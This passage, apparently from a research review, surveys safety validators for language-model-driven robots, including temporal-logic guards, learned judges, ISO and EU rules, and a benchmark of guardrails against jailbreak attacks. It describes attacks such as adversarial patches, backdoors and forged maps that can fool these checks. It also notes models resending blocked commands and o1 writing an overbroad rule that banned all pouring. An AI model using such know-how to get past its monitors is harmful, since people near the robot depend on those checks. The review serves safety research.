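The highest rate is 4.8 times the lowest, although every model had the same robot, instructions and limits. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the ranking matters less than the spread. Swapping models may multiply the bad commands that the validator has to catch, and ordinary task scores would not reliably reveal the increase. Telling the model its limits helped a little. When Cardenas and colleagues hid the numerical limits from GPT-5.2 but still enforced them, its rate rose from 9% to 12%.

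The validator stopped all the commands that exceeded its limits, but the study counted a command as out of policy only if the validator had blocked it. The result therefore shows that the limits worked as written, but not that the permitted commands were safe. A robot moving well below 1 metre per second can still hit a person. An optional guard blocks forward movement within 0.35 metres of an obstacle, which equals the stopping distance at full speed with the reaction time and brakes assumed earlier. Cardenas and colleagues leave other collision avoidance to separate controllers because the language models took 1.3 to 2.3 seconds on average for each turn.

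Rejecting a command can also stall the robot. About a fifth of task failures involved a model that kept sending the same blocked command, and ROSClaw had no automatic way to break the loop.

### When the model scores its own actions

Unlike the other three systems, RoVer scores actions by how closely they resemble a demonstration. Its scoring model was trained to prefer whichever of two actions is numerically closer to what a human expert did. A one-centimetre deviation toward a wine glass therefore counts the same as one away from it. The method improves competence, particularly when objects are in unfamiliar positions, but Dai and colleagues did not measure collisions or any other harm. With policies that output action chunks, RoVer scores only the first action of each chunk, so it would miss drift that begins later.

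Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling VLA Action Self-Verification via VLM Token Probability Bucketing*, removed the need for a separate scoring model. Their VLA generates 16 candidate chunks and converts each into a string of L tokens, c₁ to c_L. The model's language component then calculates how probable each token is, given the camera image and the tokens before it, and averages the logarithms:

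score = (1/L) × Σ log p(c_i | image, instruction, earlier tokens)

A high score means the chunk resembles what the demonstrators did in similar situations. The robot runs the chunk with the highest score. All the candidates share one image, so the model processes it only once. Scoring 64 candidates added less than 0.2 seconds.

The method is good at discarding unlucky samples. When the researchers added noise to all but one candidate, the model picked the clean one almost every time once the noise reached 10%. Average success on real robots rose by 17.1 percentage points. There was also some evidence of safer movement. In four difficult simulated tasks, the share of runs in which the robot hit something before grasping its target fell from 14–46% to 0–14%.

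It has serious gaps as a defence against edge actions. It always runs one of its 16 candidates, so if all of them are dangerous, it picks the most typical one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it favours the most frequent demonstrated action over the best one, and that it can't meaningfully score kinds of action missing from the training data, which may include an emergency stop halfway through a task. They reply that the score depends on the current image, so a detour scores well in scenes where demonstrators made detours. That is a fair answer for common obstacles, but it doesn't help with the traps in *EnvTrap*, where the usual action is the harmful one.

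The larger problem is that the same model chooses the action and scores it, using the same image. A patch that makes a wrong movement probable is likely to raise its score as well, and a backdoor could do the same. Nobody has tested this on the method. A check that uses separate sensors would not share the weakness.

Separate learned judges also make mistakes. In *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the best of thirteen detectors based on vision-language models reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77 at telling whether a robot's attempt had succeeded, where guessing would score 0.5. These detectors judged each attempt after it ended, and predicting the outcome beforehand is presumably no easier.

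Learned judges are still the only practical way to catch some hazards, because a distance sensor can't detect that a box is holding up something heavy. Liu and colleagues point out that checks on a running robot have very little time, so it is hard to use a large model at every step. One answer is to run two checks at different speeds. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a fast loop that uses a control barrier function and a slow loop, running about once per second, in which larger models monitor the task and turn instructions into formal rules. The slow loop can enforce a rule about which rooms to avoid, but it would react much too late to a hand reaching into a drawer.

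### Safety functions in standards and law

Industrial robots already have safety functions, such as emergency stops and monitored speed limits, that don't rely on the program moving the arm. The main international standard for them is ISO 10218. ISO revised its first part in February 2025 as *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the previous version, from 2011, required only a few safety functions and the new one requires more than 20. IDEC, a maker of safety equipment, lists a new clause on cybersecurity and a binding annex on how well each safety function must perform. Mitsubishi Electric explains that the second part of the standard, which covers installing a robot in a workplace, classes safety functions as required, optional or conditional, and that the emergency stop is required.

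Industry accounts differ on how reliable these functions must be. The old standard generally required "performance level d", the second highest of five levels, with a design that still works after any single fault. IBF Solutions says the new version has largely dropped this general requirement and assigns a level to each function. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* says the old level remains as one of several minimum options. They may be describing different parts of the standard, since IBF Solutions refers mainly to Part 2 and KEBA to the annex of Part 1.

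One of the options KEBA describes is a probability of dangerous failure below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one failure in 258 years of continuous use. The learned guard in *EnvTrap* missed more than one in twenty unfamiliar hazards. These figures can't be compared directly, because the first is about equipment breaking and the second is about a model misjudging a scene. But none of the learned checks described here has been shown to be nearly as reliable as engineers expect an emergency stop to be.

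The ISO standard also leaves out many of the robots most likely to use VLAs near untrained people. Its first part does not cover household products, healthcare robots, or service robots in places open to the public.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) is due to replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, where appropriate to the circumstances and risks. If a machine has "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy, its control system must not make it act outside its defined task and movement space. This comes close to a legal duty to check actions against a boundary, although the Regulation does not prescribe how.

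According to the European Parliament's summary, an independent body must also assess any safety component with self-evolving behaviour that uses machine learning to ensure a safety function. The same applies to machines with such a system built in, unless the system's maker has already put it on the market separately. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" covers a model that stops learning before installation. Intertek (2025), a company that tests and certifies products, argues that it does, because the model's unpredictability comes from training. On that reading, most learned validators that protect people would need outside assessment.

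The rule applies to learning systems that ensure safety, so a VLA that only chooses movements would seem to fall outside it if conventional equipment provides the protection. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep the final stop separate from the learned policy and to build it from laser scanners, fixed limits and simple logic. Such a stop is much easier to test than a neural network. It would prevent the robot from hitting a person at 1.4 metres per second, but not from pouring detergent into a glass.

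## Checking whole plans, and what checks miss

A validator can stop a plan like the one that carries detergent from a drinking glass into the coffee maker only if its rules take earlier steps into account. Researchers often write such rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must always, never or eventually happen in a sequence.

### A rule about pouring

In this notation, the rule "never pour while a person's hand is below the container" becomes

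G ¬(pouring ∧ hand_below)

G means "at every step", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Software converts the formula into an automaton, a machine that is always in one of a few states. It starts in a state called "kept" and moves permanently to "broken" at the first step where both facts are true. The table shows two plans in the same scene.

| Step | Hand below the jug? | Plan that passes | Plan that fails |
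|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Lift the jug | Lift the jug |
| 2 | Yes | Hold it over the glass | Hold it over the glass |
| 3 | Yes | Wait | Pour (rule broken) |
| 4 | No | Pour | Set the jug down |

Nobody can know in advance when the hand will move away, so a check made before the robot starts relies on a guess. The validator must check again just before the pour and keep checking until the pour ends.

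Other rules depend on the past. For the toaster, a designer might write ¬scraping W unplugged, which means that the robot may not scrape until the toaster is unplugged. The automaton must now record whether the toaster has been unplugged, so it can distinguish the two toaster plans that a list of skills could not. But once the robot has unplugged the toaster, the rule stays satisfied even if someone plugs it back in. A safer version is G(scraping → unplugged), which requires the toaster to be unplugged whenever the robot scrapes.

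The facts in a formula also need definitions. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, includes the rule that a container must stay on the table until its lid is on. Its simulator counts a spill when a container has lost more than 15% of its contents. If a robot splashed a tenth of a jug of boiling water over someone, that would not count as a spill. The simulator can measure the loss exactly, but a robot in a kitchen has to estimate it from camera images.

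### Formulas, short programs and a second model

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that lets people state their rules for a robot in English. A language model translates the rules into temporal logic, and an expert checks the formulas. An automaton then tracks the robot's actions, blocks any that would break a rule, and sends the planner the reason so that it can try another action.

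The researchers tested this with GPT-4 on 20 household tasks in VirtualHome, with one to five rules per task. In the more realistic of two experiments, GPT-4 followed all the rules in 30% of runs when it wasn't told them and in 62% when its prompt included them in an expert's wording. With the Safety Chip, it followed them all in 94% of runs, or 100% once experts had verified the formulas. Task success with the verified formulas was 98%. Newer models would probably follow written rules better than GPT-4 did. The 100% result shows only that the software enforced its rules when the simulator gave the automaton true facts about every object. The test didn't measure whether the rules covered every danger.

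An expert can't check new formulas each time a robot enters a room. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which uses a language model to write the formulas as the robot works. The model receives general rules, such as not harming anyone, and the robot's current map. It doesn't receive the user's request, so a malicious request cannot influence it directly. In simulation, RoboGuard reduced the share of harmful requests that the robot carried out from 92.3% to 2.3%, and the robot still completed all ten kinds of safe task.

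Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the generated formulas, but they don't prove that the formulas are the right ones. When they had the model write the formulas without first reasoning step by step, the rate of harmful plans in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, although the part covered by the proof had not changed.

Rules can also be short programs. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives each rule a trigger, a condition and a response. Its pouring rule runs whenever the robot is about to pour, and stops the robot unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. A check takes about a millisecond. With 12 handwritten rules, the robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks in the test, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. The pouring rule alone covered 96 of the 250 hazardous cases.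 But this rule checks only the target, so it would not protect a hand held under the jug unless someone added a condition for hands.

*RoboSafe* (2025) has a guard model write such checks for each action, using current observations and stored examples. Some checks cover several steps, such as requiring the robot to take a fork out of the microwave before switching it on, turn off the stove within a set number of steps, or follow one action immediately with another. In its developers' tests, harmful completions fell from 84.1% to 4.8%, and safe completions fell from 96.2% to 89.0%. The robot safely completed only 32% of long tasks, up from 8%.

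The same study tested ThinkSafe, which uses a second model to judge whether each action is harmful. Harmful completions fell to 7.6%, almost as low as with RoboSafe, but a model can achieve that by flagging most actions as harmful, and safe completions also fell, from 96.2% to 24.1%.

### The guards on equal terms

These results come from different tests, most of them run by the guards' own developers. In October 2026, a separate team, Wang, Wang and colleagues, compared six guards on the same simulated robot in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*. The robot had 17 skills and operated in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household interiors. The team gave it 300 safe tasks and 300 unsafe ones, and prepared the unsafe requests with five published attack methods. They ran all the tasks with two planners, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2.

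Three of the guards rely on a model's judgement. Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard are trained to recognise unsafe content, and the versions shown here read only the text of the instruction. MADRA has several language models debate whether an instruction is safe.

| Guard | Harmful completions, GPT-4o | Harmful completions, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Safe tasks wrongly stopped, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Guard's own time per safe task, GPT-4o |
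|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 41.9% | – | – |
| RoboSafe | 5.8% | 15.1% | 74.9% | 22.8 s |
| MADRA | 13.4% | 24.6% | 5.7% | 9.7 s |
| EMBGuard | 19.7% | 17.5% | 18.1% | under 1 s |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 20.1% | 17.7% | 2.7% | under 1 s |
| RoboGuard | 23.9% | 23.7% | 3.3% | 7.6 s |
| AgentSpec | 35.6% | 31.6% | 3.7% | about 0 s |

With GPT-4o, RoboSafe prevented 88% of the harmful completions, and AgentSpec prevented 26%. But RoboSafe also wrongly stopped 91% of the safe tasks, and the robot's success rate on them fell from 64.8% to 11.3%. With AgentSpec, the success rate was 63.8%. Safe tasks took 4.45 times as long with RoboSafe, 2.77 times with RoboGuard, 2.67 times with MADRA and 1.03 times with AgentSpec.

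Whether RoboSafe is worth using depends on how common attacks are. If one request in 1,000 is an attack like those in the benchmark, RoboSafe causes about 1,300 safe tasks to fail for each harmful completion it prevents. AgentSpec causes about 80 to fail, though this figure is rough because it rests on a difference of about three tasks in the test. A homeowner would soon switch RoboSafe off. Operators of a chemical laboratory, where one bad action could kill someone, might accept many interruptions, but probably not a robot that fails at nearly nine tasks in ten.

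These results differ sharply from RoboSafe's own, although both studies used AI2-THOR, GPT-4o as the planner and tasks from the same collection. Wang and colleagues blame oversensitive checks written by the guard model. The examples stored in its memory may also have differed. The RoboSafe paper reports times of 0.15 seconds with the guard and 0.13 without, which probably exclude most of the guard model's reasoning time.

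AgentSpec's results vary just as much. The rate of harmful completions was 0% in its developers' test, about 66% in RoboSafe's and 36% in the benchmark. Its developers wrote their rules from descriptions of the risks in their own test, so the results probably depend more on the quality of each rule set than on the software that enforces it.

RoboGuard's result is harder to interpret. With GPT-4o, the benchmark recorded an intervention in only 18% of the unsafe tasks, yet harmful completions fell by 24 percentage points, more than blocking 18% of tasks could achieve. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to RoboGuard's ability to make the planner try again, so they may not have counted a successful second plan as an intervention.

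Giving the judging models a camera image made them worse at stopping harm. With GPT-4o, harmful completions rose from 20.1% to 28.6% for Llama Guard and from 19.7% to 32.4% for EMBGuard. Wang and colleagues suggest that a picture full of ordinary household objects makes a dangerous request look harmless. False alarms also fell, so the image seems to have made the judging models more lenient overall.

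### Five ways a check can fail

**Missing rules.** Putting a kettle on the stove is usually safe, but not if the kettle is filled with wine. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules in AgentSpec's tests, its check for unsuitable objects on a burner missed this case. In RoboGuard's tests, the model sometimes had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. A broader rule can close such gaps, but it can also block safe actions. When told to prevent unsafe pouring, o1 banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant.

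Liu and colleagues, in their survey of attacks and defences, say that checks on plans are limited mainly by how much their rules cover. Reusable templates help with common hazards, and *SafeManip* (2026) provides them for robot arms, including rules against collisions, unstable grasps and spills. But someone has to think of a hazard before a template can cover it, and the template still has to be applied to the right objects.

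A correct safety rule can still allow a dangerous action if the robot has false information. For example, if the robot has a burner recorded as off but a visitor has turned it on, a rule against putting plastic on a hot burner would let the robot set a plastic bowl there. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate map. An ordinary delay in updating the map can cause the same problem. In one of their demonstrations, RoboGuard had no rule about a person until the robot had found that person and added them to its map.

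A validator can detect a danger too late for the robot to prevent harm. Suppose a robot is pouring hot water from 20 centimetres above a glass when a child reaches under the spout. Even if the validator reacts instantly, the arm might need 0.5 seconds to tilt the jug back, and the last of the water takes another 0.2 seconds to fall. A hand moving at 1 metre per second covers 70 centimetres in that time, so the rule should forbid pouring while a hand is within about 70 centimetres, not just while one is below the jug. Ravichandran and colleagues accept that temporal logic may be unsuitable when the physics of a movement is critical to safety.

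A fast check can still come late in the task. AgentSpec's check takes almost no time, but it runs just before each action. In the benchmark, the tasks it stopped had already run for 51% to 115% of the time the same tasks took without a guard. By then the robot might have filled the kettle and switched it on. Llama Guard, which checks only the instruction, stopped tasks after 2% to 6% of the unguarded time, but with less information about what the robot was going to do.

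Safety rules can leave a robot with no permitted action. For example, one rule requires the robot to turn off the stove within two steps, and another forbids it to come within a metre of a child. If a child is standing in front of the stove, the robot can't obey both. In three tests on a real robot, the Safety Chip detected that the rules contradicted the task and ended the task safely. However, the rules don't always allow this. In another Safety Chip example, the robot tried to stop after putting a book on a shelf, but its rules still required it to deliver the mail. Designers have to decide in advance which rule takes priority, and they can't foresee every conflict.

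**Stopping can be an unsafe fallback.** If a validator freezes a robot's arm mid-pour because a hand is in the way, the jug stays tilted and water keeps flowing onto the hand. The robot should tilt the jug back before stopping. One of o1's rules for self-driving cars required a sudden stop for any obstacle within five metres, which could cause a rear-end collision. An attacker may also trigger such a stop.

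### Comparing an action with its predicted result

Some newer robots use a world-action model, which predicts how the scene will change as well as what the robot should do. In principle, a validator could inspect the predicted images before the robot moves and reject the action if they show, for example, a cup falling off the table.

The prediction is also useful once the robot is moving. According to *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* (2026), most such models stop using the prediction once they have produced the actions. An earlier system called FFDC keeps the prediction and compares it with new camera images. If the prediction shows the cup in the gripper but the camera shows it still on the table, the robot cuts the remaining actions short or makes a new plan, instead of finishing an action chunk based on an outdated view. But the comparison can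 reveal an error only after the robot has started to make it, which is too late if the robot is pouring boiling water on someone's hand.

A plausible prediction doesn't guarantee a safe action. *BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) found that the action a model executes may not match the future it predicts. The review *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) concludes that designers should test whether the two match instead of assuming that the model's design ensures it. A safer check would give the proposed movement to a separate simulator or model to predict its effects. The separate guard in *EnvTrap* worked this way.

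### Limits, models or inputs

Researchers disagree about where to put most of the effort. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* for safeguards outside the model that it cannot bypass. They point out that any model will eventually be used in a situation its training didn't cover, and without an outside limit, nothing then stops a bad action. Engineers can also test an outside limit, such as a cap on force, separately and keep it when they replace the model. But a force limit doesn't prevent harmful actions that need little force, such as handing a knife to a toddler.

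The argument for better models starts from that weakness, since nobody can write a rule for every hazard like a kettle of wine on a hot stove, but a model that can predict what will happen doesn't need one. Better models can also reduce the validator's work, as the differences between models in the ROSClaw tests suggest. This argument is getting stronger because models are improving quickly. But Kim and colleagues note that training data rarely contain catastrophic failures, and an attacker looks for the cases where the model is still wrong. A lower error rate also doesn't limit how much harm a single error can do.

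To make inputs trustworthy, Liu and colleagues propose that every piece of information should carry its source, its age and the decisions it may influence. A printed sign could then help the robot understand a corridor but could not redirect a medicine delivery. This protects both the model and the validator, since both fail if they receive a forged map. Securing inputs can also take little work. The Vision 60, for example, needed a login rather than changes to how it walked or planned. However, a trusted source can be dishonest or mistaken, and an accurate picture can still show a trap, as in *EnvTrap*.

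These approaches cover different failures, which is a good reason to combine them. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 0.1% of attacks get past all three. If all three depend on the same camera and the attacker has covered its lens, as many as 10% might get through. Adding a second model that uses the same images may help less than adding a simple sensor under the spout. Liu and colleagues warn that a judge can also share the planner's weaknesses if both use the same kind of model.

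Even independent layers can all miss a danger that nobody considered. They can also disagree, for example when the plan requires the robot to finish lifting a patient but a force limit requires it to stop. Their false alarms also add up. If each of three layers wrongly stops 5% of safe tasks, independently of the others, together they stop about 14%.
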